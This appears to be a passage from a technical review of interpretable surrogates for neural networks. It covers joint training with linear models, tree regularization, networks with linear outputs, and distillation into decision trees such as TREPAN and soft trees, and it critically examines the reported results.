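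At α = 0.8 on the same data, error and disagreement are both lower than with separate training, so joint training does not always reduce accuracy. The algebra rules this out, but only for a perfectly trained network. Real networks overfit, and keeping them slightly closer to a linear model may reduce that. The network trained alone may also have been worse than usual, since the error at α = 0.9 was lower still, at 0.204. In the 2025 paper, the error of a separately trained housing network had a spread of 0.02, so an improvement of 0.016 could be due to chance.

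Wine is the exception. With α at 0.7 or above, joint training produced more disagreement than separate training, reaching 0.086 at α = 0.9. Charalampakos and Koutsopoulos suggest that the penalty had too little weight for a target that a linear model predicts poorly. Too little weight would explain a small improvement, but not an increase in disagreement. Perhaps the linear model was still adjusting to the network when training stopped. Refitting it to the finished network by least squares would show whether this was the cause. Refitting is a sensible last step anyway, because it can't increase the disagreement on the rows used for the fit.

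The penalty also can't correct a surrogate that uses the wrong input but matches the network on every row, as in the x₁² example. The disagreement there is already zero, so the penalty doesn't change either model.

### Choosing the balance during training

Charalampakos and colleagues (2025) let the weight α vary. At each step they update the linear model, then choose the α that makes the combined gradient for the network as short as possible. Unless the two gradients cancel, a small step against the combined gradient lowers both the prediction loss and the disagreement.

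On Adult, the paper reports that the disagreement fell from 0.08 to 0.000012, while the network's F1 score (a measure of how well it finds the positive cases without false alarms) fell from 0.78 to 0.77. A linear model trained on the labels scored 0.72. These figures are hard to reconcile. Outputs that differ by about 0.003 lead to the same decision for almost everyone, so the linear surrogate should also score about 0.77. It would then score 0.05 higher than the ordinary linear model and could replace the network. The paper also gives the disagreement a spread of 0.004, which is hundreds of times its average. That is impossible if the spread is the standard deviation of a few numbers that can't be negative.

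The paper's abstract reports that accuracy fell by less than 3 points, but the F1 score fell from 0.86 to 0.82 on MAGIC, one of the paper's four tabular datasets.

Charalampakos and colleagues reject a variant that may be more useful. It adds a term that keeps the new network's outputs close to those of a conventionally trained one. On California Housing, the error stayed at 0.23 and the disagreement fell from 0.31 to 0.08. They call the variant inferior on both prediction and disagreement, but it predicted better than their main method on all four tabular datasets. An analyst who needs to preserve accuracy should probably try the variant first.

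### Penalties that favour small trees

The readable model can also be a decision tree. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, penalise the size of the tree needed to imitate the network rather than the disagreement itself:

1. Fit a decision tree to the network's current yes-or-no answers.
2. Count how many tests the tree applies to a typical case.
3. Add that number, times a chosen weight, to the network's prediction loss.

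The count has no usable gradient, because a tree changes in jumps as the network's weights change. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, small network to estimate the count from the main network's weights, and use the gradient of that estimate.

The tree penalty was tested on speech recordings and on hospital data, including records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Among networks that a tree of two to ten tests could imitate, those trained with the tree penalty had an area under the curve 0.05 to 0.1 higher than those trained with standard penalties on the weights. A sepsis specialist found the tree for predicting mechanical ventilation sensible because it used measures of breathing. The tree for predicting deaths in hospital was odder, in ways a doctor would want to know about before relying on the network. It gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk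 and some with organ failure a low one.

The network still makes the predictions, and the tree is used only to explain them. The two agreed on 81 to 93 per cent of test cases, depending on the task. Agreement was lowest for predicting deaths in hospital, where the tree's reasons led to a different answer from the network's in nearly one case in five.

A single small tree is often too crude for all inputs. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) uses a separate tree for each of several regions chosen in advance. *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability* (2019) uses local linear models instead. During training, it fits one to the network's outputs around each case and penalises the error of that fit. These trees and linear models also accompany the network rather than replace it.

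### Mixtures of linear models

Seo, Lin and Li (2021), in *Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks*, use a trained network to guide the fitting of readable models, which then make the predictions. They group the training cases by the values in the network's hidden layers, then merge groups whose linear models predict alike. They fit a linear model to each remaining group, using its real cases and artificial cases labeled with the network's predictions. The prediction for a new case is a weighted average of these models' predictions, with weights that depend only on the case's original inputs.

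When the network and the linear model are trained together, the linear model computes the prediction, so there is no need to check whether it matches the network. Seo and colleagues state that their method is not meant to explain a network already in use.

On California Housing, a mixture of 30 linear models had a typical error of 0.584, compared with 0.517 for the network and 0.727 for a single linear regression, so it recovered about two-thirds of the network's advantage over the regression. The mixture also showed that older houses tended to be worth more near the coast and less inland, a difference that a single regression would average away.

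The resulting mixture can still be hard to read. For bike rentals, it needed 150 linear models. For detecting Parkinson's disease from voice recordings, it needed only three, but one of them had 700 nonzero coefficients. For the housing data, Seo and colleagues could not find a concise rule for which houses belong to which group.

SEE-Net (Seo and Li, 2024, *Explainable machine learning by SEE-Net*) deals with part of this problem by making the choice of group readable too. Seo and Li first train a guiding network to sort cases into groups that suit linear prediction. They then train a logistic regression to reproduce the sorting, while refitting the linear models within the groups. The objective is the prediction loss plus a penalty on the mismatch between the two sortings. After training, the analyst drops the guiding network and predicts with the readable model alone. This model used no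 more than six groups in any of Seo and Li's tests.

SEE-Net beat logistic regression on handwritten digits, with an area under the curve of 0.999 against 0.957. On two medical datasets it scored 0.761 against 0.739 and 0.778 against 0.765, and neither difference was statistically significant. Seo and Li write that SEE-Net consistently beats logistic regression by a notable margin, but the case for it on ordinary tables of data is still weak. On images, the "readable" models take some of their inputs from filters that the guiding network learned, so part of the network stays in use.

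A simpler approach is to let a readable rule decide some cases and a black box decide the rest, though the rule then explains only the cases it decides. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes versions that learn the rule and the set of cases it decides together, and that use the share of cases in that set as a measure of transparency.

### Networks with a linear output

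The designs that come closest to combining a network with a linear model build the linear formula into the network. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, call theirs PiNets. The prediction is

f(x) = a + π₁(x)z₁ + π₂(x)z₂ + …

where the z's are inputs that a person can understand, often the original ones. A network computes the coefficients π separately for every case. The readable part makes the prediction in the sense that the last step is a weighted sum anyone can check, but the weights come from a calculation that nobody can follow.

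Accurate predictions don't guarantee sensible coefficients. Lobet and Chiaromonte trained PiNets to tell whether an image contained a triangle, and looked at which pixels got high coefficients. When the part of the network that produces the coefficients had an unsuitable design, the predictions were accurate but the coefficients looked random. With a better design, high coefficients tended to fall on the triangles.

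*Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues, 2026) shows that the coefficients in a similar design can be badly misleading. If the true function is x₁ + 3x₂, the correct output for x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 4 is 14. The network can produce this with the coefficients 1 and 3, but also with 7 and 0. If it always sets the first coefficient to (x₁ + 3x₂)/x₁ and the second to 0, it predicts correctly whenever x₁ isn't zero, but x₂ never appears to matter.

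The coefficient is wrong because it is not the slope. When x₁ changes, the coefficients change as well, so the effect of a small change is

∂f/∂x₁ = π₁(x) + z₁ ∂π₁/∂x₁ + z₂ ∂π₂/∂x₁ + …

when the z's are the original inputs. A reader of the explanation sees only the first term.

The original version of the design that Hammer and colleagues studied also penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes, to keep explanations short. They argue correctly that this makes the problem worse, but their own example doesn't show it. With inputs of 2 and 4, the coefficients 7 and 0 give the same output as 1 and 3, which is 14, but they have a larger sum, so the penalty counts against them. However, 0 and 3.5 also give 14, and their sum is smaller than that of 1 and 3. For a given output, the penalty is smallest when only the largest input has a nonzero coefficient, with the constant counting as an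 input of size 1.

This happened in their experiment, where the true function was 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. For a case where both inputs were small, the true slopes were 0.67 and 0.90, but the network's coefficients were −0.005 and 0.009, and the constant made up nearly the whole prediction. The network's error on test data was still close to the lowest possible, at 0.0115 compared with 0.0100.

Their repair is another disagreement penalty. They create artificial points between a case and similar cases, make predictions for these points with the original case's coefficients, and penalise the squared difference between those predictions and the network's outputs. In the experiment, this brought the coefficients to 0.66 and 0.91 and left the error almost unchanged. On seven real datasets, the repaired network had an average area under the curve of 0.818, up from 0.808. Hammer and colleagues call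 this competitive with the best black boxes, which reached 0.829. Plain logistic regression reached 0.820, so on average there was little reason to use the network on these datasets.

### The network already in use

All these methods produce a new predictor. If an insurer already prices policies with a network and trains a second one jointly with a linear model, the linear model describes the second network, and its fidelity score measures how well it matches that network. On Adult, the R² of 0.97 is for a network with an accuracy of 0.836. The linear surrogate for the network with an accuracy of 0.850 reached only 0.57, and training a different network can't raise that figure.

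The insurer can switch to the new network, and the explanation will then apply to future prices. But the insurer would have to check the new network's accuracy and its treatment of different groups from scratch, and customers who ask about last year's premiums would still need an explanation of the old one. Outside auditors can't use joint training. Tan and colleagues, for example, could fit a mimic to COMPAS scores but couldn't retrain COMPAS.

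## Distilling the network into a decision tree, and how that differs

Joint training simplifies a network until a linear model can approximate it, whereas distillation into a decision tree leaves the network unchanged and grows the tree until it approximates the network closely enough. The analyst can then present the tree as an explanation of the network or replace the network with it.

The simplest way to distill a network into a decision tree is to replace the labels in the data with the network's predictions and run an ordinary tree-growing program. Each test in the tree divides the rows, so the lower branches soon run short of data. In a heart-disease dataset of 303 patients, a tree with 16 leaves has an average of about 19 patients per leaf, which is too few to choose another test reliably. But the network can classify any patient, including an invented one, so the analyst can generate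 more cases wherever a branch has too few.

### Growing the tree

Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, built a program called TREPAN on this idea in the mid-1990s. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the training cases and use its predicted classes in place of the labels.
2. Start with a single leaf. From then on, expand the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of cases that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is the tree's agreement with the network on those cases.
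3. Choose a test for that leaf using at least 1,000 cases. If too few training cases reach it, generate artificial ones that satisfy every test on the path so far, and run the network on them.
4. Stop splitting a leaf once there is 95 per cent confidence that the network puts at least 95 per cent of the cases there in one class.
5. Stop altogether at 15 tests.
6. Measure fidelity on real cases that played no part in growing the tree.

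The rule in step 2 gives priority to the leaf where effort will raise overall fidelity most. A leaf that 40 per cent of cases reach, with 90 per cent agreement, scores 0.04, so it comes before a leaf that 5 per cent reach with 50 per cent agreement, which scores 0.025.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer. The table compares its trees with those from C4.5, a standard decision-tree program that they trained on the labels.

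| Dataset | Network's accuracy | C4.5 tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's accuracy | TREPAN tree's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA that switches genes on) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. They also had fewer tests, especially on protein-coding DNA, where TREPAN used 10 and C4.5 used 155. Part of the difference is that TREPAN allows tests that combine conditions, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". If each condition is counted separately, TREPAN used 36 on protein-coding DNA and C4.5 used 155, while on promoters TREPAN used more than C4.5.

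On the heart data, fitting a tree to the network made it match the network's predictions more closely. The C4.5 tree was 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the network, so the two must have disagreed on at least 13.5 per cent of patients. TREPAN's tree, which was fitted to the network, disagreed with it on only 5.9 per cent.

The fidelity on promoters is less impressive than it sounds. The network was wrong on 9.4 per cent of sequences, and the tree gave the correct answer for about 60 per cent of those. That share can be calculated from the two accuracies and the fidelity because, with two classes, one model must be right whenever they disagree. Correcting the network's errors is useful if the tree is used for prediction, but someone who consulted it to find out why the network had made a mistake would usually be reading the reasons for a different answer.

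TREPAN draws each input of an artificial case separately, so it can produce patients with combinations of readings that no real patient has. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fit a mixture of normal distributions to the training data, which keeps some of the relations between inputs, and sample from it only cases that reach the branch. An older method generates cases for the whole tree and discards those that miss the branch, so it would have to generate about a million cases to get 1,000 in a branch that one case in 1,000 reaches.

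On five datasets, Bastani and colleagues extracted trees that followed a neural network more closely than trees from CART, another standard program, but often not by much. On breast cancer data, their tree had an F1 score of 0.956 against the network's answers, compared with 0.949 for CART. They also prove that as the number of generated cases grows, the extracted tree converges to the one that the same growing rule would produce from unlimited data. This guarantee covers only sampling error, so even with unlimited data the tree can still differ from the network.

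### Soft trees

A test on one pixel says little about an image. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, therefore use every input in every test, and make the outcome of each test a probability. At node i, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is

pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ))

where σ is the S-shaped logistic curve, wᵢ holds one weight per input, bᵢ is a constant and β sets how sharp the decision is. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance P(ℓ | x) of reaching leaf ℓ. Each leaf holds a fixed list of class probabilities, Q(k | ℓ), which is the same for every case that arrives there.

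These probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so ordinary network training can adjust all the tests at once, whereas TREPAN has to choose them one by one. For a case with target probabilities T(k), the loss is

L(x) = −Σ P(ℓ | x) Σ T(k) log Q(k | ℓ)

with the outer sum over leaves and the inner one over classes. A leaf is penalised for giving low probability to the target class, in proportion to the chance of reaching it. (The formula printed in the paper takes one more logarithm, of a negative number, which can't be intended. The version here follows the paper's wording.) A further penalty discourages tests that send almost every case the same way, because training otherwise tended to get stuck on them.

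The training targets mix the true labels with the network's predictions, so the tree is partly a model of the outcome and partly an imitation of the network. On the MNIST digits, Frosst and Hinton's tree of depth 8 reached 94.45 per cent accuracy when trained on labels alone and 96.76 per cent with the mixed targets, which closed about half the gap to the network's 99.21 per cent. The gap closed less on a dataset of printed letters, where using the predictions of a group of networks that scored 95.9 per cent raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0 to 81.0 per cent.

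These accuracies also limit the possible range of fidelity. The distilled digit tree must have agreed with the network on between 96.0 and 97.6 per cent of test images. But the tree trained only on labels must have agreed with it on between 93.7 and 95.2 per cent, so most of the distilled tree's agreement comes from the tree and the network both usually being right.

Frosst and Hinton use the tree itself to make predictions, so the path through the tree is the actual reason for each one. They write that the tree "works in a completely different way" from the network, which would be a serious flaw if they were using it to explain the network's predictions.

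People may not be able to read that path. A complete tree of depth 8 has 255 tests, each with 784 pixel weights, so a single prediction involves eight tests and 6,272 weights. Frosst and Hinton display each test's weights as a picture, which works for images. In a smaller tree, the picture for one test that separates 3s from 8s shows that it depends on ink in the two places where the ends of a 3 would join up. For a spectrum or an insurance table, people would have to read each test as a linear model, with all the problems of reading linear weights, including large weights on inputs that only cancel interference.

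### When a tree can be extracted quickly

Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, asks when the tree can be found in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The method should, with high probability, produce a tree that disagrees with the network on at most a small share of cases.

If the analyst can only query the network, the problem is NP-hard in general, even when the network computes a small tree exactly, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Boix-Adserà avoids this by using the values of the network's internal nodes as well as its outputs, and making a strong assumption about them.

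Each partial path from the root of the hidden tree corresponds to a statement such as "x₃ is 1 and x₇ is 0". The assumption is that for every such statement, some weighted sum of the network's node values, with weights below a fixed size, equals 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false. This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store meaningful features as weighted sums of their node values. The inputs must also all be 0 or 1.

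The method then has two stages:

1. Test each single condition by fitting a linear model from the node values to it. Keep the conditions that fit well, extend each with one more condition, and test again, down to the depth of the tree.
2. Combine the surviving statements into the tree that best matches the network's outputs.

The search stays manageable because, when node values are limited in size, small weights on them can represent only a limited number of such statements. If the inputs are independent random bits, the running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, the number of nodes and the size of the tree. For other distributions, it also grows with 2^r, where r is the tree's depth. That factor is 32 at depth 5 and 262,144 at depth 18.

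Boix-Adserà tested the method on networks trained to reproduce random trees over 100 binary inputs. With five trees of depth 5, it recovered four essentially perfectly, and its version of the fifth was right on 97 per cent of inputs. It needed about 540,000 linear fits, 0.02 per cent of the number an exhaustive search would take. When it kept a much shorter list of statements, accuracy fell to between 69 and 81 per cent.

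These networks had learned a tree because the data came from a tree. Boix-Adserà acknowledges that networks often learn functions that no small tree can match, and the theorem doesn't cover them. Where the theorem applies, every step of the resulting tree is tied to the network's internal values, which is better evidence about the network than TREPAN's agreement on outputs. This still doesn't prove that the network uses those steps, because linear fits to the nodes of untrained language models can also succeed, as happened in the dead-salmon tests on BERT.

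### Whether the same tree comes out twice

If a different sample changes the first test in a tree, every test below it may change too. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, measured how often this happens. They trained a single random forest and fitted 100 trees of depth three to its answers, each using a fresh set of 1,000 artificial cases.

The most common arrangement of tests appeared in 44 of the 100 repetitions on mammogram data and in 11 on measurements of breast cancer cells. The forest never changed, so the trees differed between repetitions only because the artificial cases did. The cell measurements include radius, perimeter and area, which carry nearly the same information, so many different trees probably fit almost equally well.

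Zhou and colleagues estimate how many cases are needed to choose reliably between two trees:

n > 2z²σ²/d²

Here d is the gap between the trees' average losses, σ is the standard deviation across cases of the difference in their losses, and z is 1.64 for a 5 per cent risk of choosing differently next time. If σ is 0.1, a gap of 0.01 requires about 540 cases and a gap of 0.001 about 54,000. With up to 100,000 cases allowed, the most common tree appeared in all 100 repetitions on the mammogram data and in 94 of 100 on the cell data.

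Hooker had found the same problem earlier with a method that checks each test separately. In a simulation in *Approximation Trees* (Zhou, Zhou and Hooker, 2018), some tests needed about a million generated cases before the whole tree came out the same every time. The trees' agreement with the forest averaged about 95 per cent and hardly improved between 10,000 and a million cases. An analyst who checked only fidelity would have stopped at 10,000, unaware that another run would give a different explanation.

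Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees from a forest that predicts diabetes risk and compared them node by node. On average, 52 per cent of nodes matched with 2,000 generated cases per node, and 67 per cent matched with 20,000. The older method, which discards cases, reached only 25 per cent. Better sampling therefore made the trees much more consistent, but a third of the nodes still varied with 20,000 cases.

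All these figures are for random forests, and there seems to be little comparable evidence for networks. They also cover only one source of variation. Retraining the black box or generating the cases differently could also change the tree.

### Trees distilled in 2026

Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network to run a simulated power grid by switching connections when lines come close to overloading. They recorded its actions in stressed states and fitted a decision tree to them, with 100 leaves and a depth of 18. The tree chose the network's top-ranked action in 78.3 per cent of test states.

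The tree nevertheless ran the grid better than the network, keeping it going for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 simulated episodes, compared with 37 for the network and 3 for doing nothing. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network did worse partly because it was only partially trained and sometimes picked poor actions at random, whereas the tree always picks the same action in the same state. A fairer test would have the network always take its top-ranked action.

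The agreement rate is less informative than it seems, because one leaf covers 89.6 per cent of the cases and always recommends the same action. If that leaf covers a similar share of the test states, a rule that always recommended its action would agree with the network in at least 68 per cent of them.

This result is also a reason not to judge a controller by its fidelity alone. A controller's mistakes affect which states it meets next, and the recorded data may contain no similar states. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) cite a relevant bound in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*. If a copy errs on a share ε of the states the original meets, its total penalty over T steps can exceed the original's by as much as T²ε. With 1 per cent errors over 100 steps and a penalty of at most 1 per step, the bound is 100, which is the penalty for failing at every step. High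 fidelity therefore doesn't guarantee good performance on such a task, and the grid tree shows that modest fidelity needn't be harmful.

Other recent work uses distillation mainly to make a model more accurate or reduce the computation it needs. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) trains networks of logic gates, which people can in principle read, with help from an ordinary neural network. Across 20 tabular datasets, it finds only that distillation could raise accuracy, and that it works best when the distillation settings are tuned as part of the model search. *Pocket Foundation Models* (2026) distils large pretrained models for tabular data into boosted trees, which run fast on ordinary processors but are too numerous to read.

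*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that distils a network into a tree, lets a user rewrite the tree's rules, and converts the rewritten rules back into an equivalent network for further training. In a study with 43 participants, people who could edit the rules understood the model better than people who could only read them, but the model they were editing had become partly their own work. In a preliminary study with 14 students, most preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones, which is a risk if the edited tree is used to make real decisions.

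### How a tree differs from a line

| | Linear or PLS companion | Distilled tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to | Often the labels, or the network's outputs if it is a mimic | The network's outputs, sometimes mixed with the labels |
| Can grow to fit better | Only up to the best linear fit | Yes, by adding tests |
| Queries the network for new cases | Usually not | Often, especially in thin branches |
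| Source of the decisions | The network | The tree if it replaces the network, otherwise the network |

The second row matters most, because a tree can keep growing to fit the network more closely, while a PLS model reaches a limit. Adding components improves the PLS model's fit only until it reaches the least-squares solution, and adding cases won't remove the error that comes from fitting a linear model to a curved function. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reports that a forest can even be converted into a single tree that gives the same output for every input. A tree usually can't match a network with continuous outputs exactly, because the network's output changes smoothly and a tree's changes in steps.

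A tree also makes it easier to report where the surrogate is weak. *ReasonX* labels each leaf with the estimated probability that the black box would give the same answer. A bank could then tell one applicant that the explanation is reliable and withhold it from another, which a single fidelity score for a linear model doesn't allow.

Which form fits better depends on the network's function, as two small cases show. Suppose a network computes the sign of x₁x₂, so that it outputs 1 if the inputs have the same sign and −1 if they don't. The inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. A tree of depth two matches this exactly:

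| | x₂ below 0 | x₂ above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| **x₁ below 0** | 1 | −1 |
| **x₁ above 0** | −1 | 1 |

The output is uncorrelated with either input, so the best linear fit is a constant 0, with an R² of 0. Adding the product x₁x₂ to the regression raises R² only to 0.56, because the product varies in magnitude and the network's output doesn't.

But standard programs may not find the four-leaf tree. The network's average output is 0 on both sides of any first split on x₁, so no first test looks better than any other. Bastani and colleagues' method stops when a split brings no gain, so with unlimited data it would stop here before its first test. With a finite sample, some test, such as x₁ > 0.3, will look best by chance. The program can still reach an exact tree from there, but it needs six leaves instead of four. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*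 points out that exact solvers, which search over whole trees instead of one test at a time, can run on a network's outputs just as well as on labels. Such a solver would find the four-leaf tree here.

Now suppose the network computes x₁ + x₂, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. A linear fit is exact and has two coefficients. A tree that divides each input into four equal ranges has 16 leaves. The variance left inside each leaf is 2 × (1/4)²/12 = 1/96, compared with a total variance of 1/6, so

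R² = 1 − (1/96)/(1/6) = 1 − 1/16 ≈ 0.94

Reaching 0.99 takes 100 leaves. For a sum of ten inputs, dividing each into four ranges again gives 0.94, but takes 4¹⁰ leaves, or about a million. The tree also describes small changes badly. Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the network's output by 0.01, but the tree's output either stays the same or jumps by 0.25.

This is a serious handicap for spectra, because an ordinary tree with 15 tests can use at most 15 wavelengths, while a chemical signal is often a sum over hundreds. Soft tests help because they can combine inputs. If a test can use the sum x₁ + x₂, 16 leaves can cut the square into diagonal strips and reach an R² of 0.99, but each test is then a linear model rather than a threshold on one input.

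A tree with a linear model in each leaf handles both examples, using four leaves for the sign and one for the sum. *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models* (Loibl, 2023) compared four ways of growing such trees, including on life insurance data. Two of them, SLIM and GUIDE, did well when effects differed between distinct groups. When interactions were smooth, all four needed many regions to perform well, which made the trees hard to interpret. The product x₁x₂ is a simple smooth interaction. With both inputs between −1 and 1, four leaves with linear models reach an R² of 0.94, and it takes ten to reach 0.99.

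Linear models can also fit a network better than ordinary trees near a single case, where the network tends to be close to linear. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports local fidelity on a diabetes dataset of 0.886 for a linear model, 0.562 for an ordinary tree and 0.920 for a tree trained like a network. It adds that the near-perfect stability of linear surrogates often comes from their inflexibility. This is a fair point, since an inflexible model will give similar coefficients whether or not they are right.

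### What trees and lines have in common

A tree that only accompanies the network can use the wrong inputs, just as a linear surrogate can, and Rudin's argument about faithfulness applies to both. Fitting the tree with as few tests as possible can even cause the mistake. Suppose the network outputs yes whenever x₁² is above 4, and x₂ equals x₁² on every row. A tree needs two tests on x₁, one at 2 and one at −2, but only one test on x₂. A program that looks for the smallest tree will choose x₂, which the network doesn't use, and the tree will still have a fidelity of 100 per cent.

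TREPAN's unrealistic cases help here. It draws x₁ and x₂ separately, so most of its artificial cases break the link between them, and the network's outputs for those cases depend only on x₁. With enough such cases, TREPAN will choose x₁. Methods that imitate the real data more closely are better for measuring fidelity but worse at exposing this mistake, so an analyst who wants both should use realistic cases to measure fidelity and unrealistic ones to choose the tree's tests.

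The power-grid study may be a real example of a tree that relies on different inputs from the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled each input to see how much the decisions depended on it. The network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on which connections were already in place. An engineer who read the tree would therefore think that the network relied mainly on the connections. Shuffling is unreliable when inputs are correlated, as loads and connections probably are, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

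Mairhöfer and colleagues use trees as their main surrogates for random forests partly because a forest is itself made of trees. That reason doesn't apply to networks, which contain no yes-or-no tests like those in a tree. Even if a tree looks like a plausible chain of reasoning, it is no more likely than a linear formula to resemble the network's calculation.

Trees also stop being readable when they get too large. Dmitruka and Freivalds consider a tree of 199 nodes small enough to inspect directly. A single path of at most 18 tests probably is, but checking the whole tree for a bad rule means going through 100 paths that share conditions. Bastani and colleagues gave 46 graduate students questions about a tree with 31 nodes, and the students did at least as well with it as with a list of rules extracted from the same data. The students had a background in machine learning and the tree was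 small, so we can infer little about how a nurse or a claims handler would cope, or about trees six times as large.

### Replacing the network or explaining it

A tree that replaces the network doesn't have to resemble it. Zhou and colleagues (2018) accept that such a tree can explain its own predictions even if chance partly determined its structure, but they want reproducible trees when a tree is meant to reveal something about the black box.

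A tree that replaces the network has to be accurate enough for the task. TREPAN's trees were between 1.4 and 3.0 percentage points less accurate than their networks. On MNIST, a distilled tree was 2.45 points less accurate, which meant about four times as many mistakes because the network made so few. The analyst should also compare the tree with the best readable model fitted directly to the labels. If that model predicts as well as the tree, there was no benefit in distilling the tree from the network.

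In one example from the 2018 paper, Zhou and colleagues used data from 836 people who had answered 88 questions to screen for severe depression. They distilled a random forest into a tree that uses at most five questions and agrees with the forest 90 per cent of the time. A clinic could use this tree in place of the forest without knowing whether the forest relied on the same five questions. It would still need to know how many depressed patients the tree misses, which can only be measured by comparing the tree's results with the diagnoses.

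If the network keeps making the decisions, a tree meant to explain them needs more than accuracy. It must also come out the same when refitted on a fresh sample, agree with the network on the case in question, and respond to changes in the same inputs as the network. The power-grid tree does well as a replacement in simulation, though it briefly pushed one line more than 20 per cent over its limit and would need safety checks. An operator could reasonably test it as a new controller but shouldn't use it to justify a switch the network made, because it would be a poor guide to the network's own decisions.
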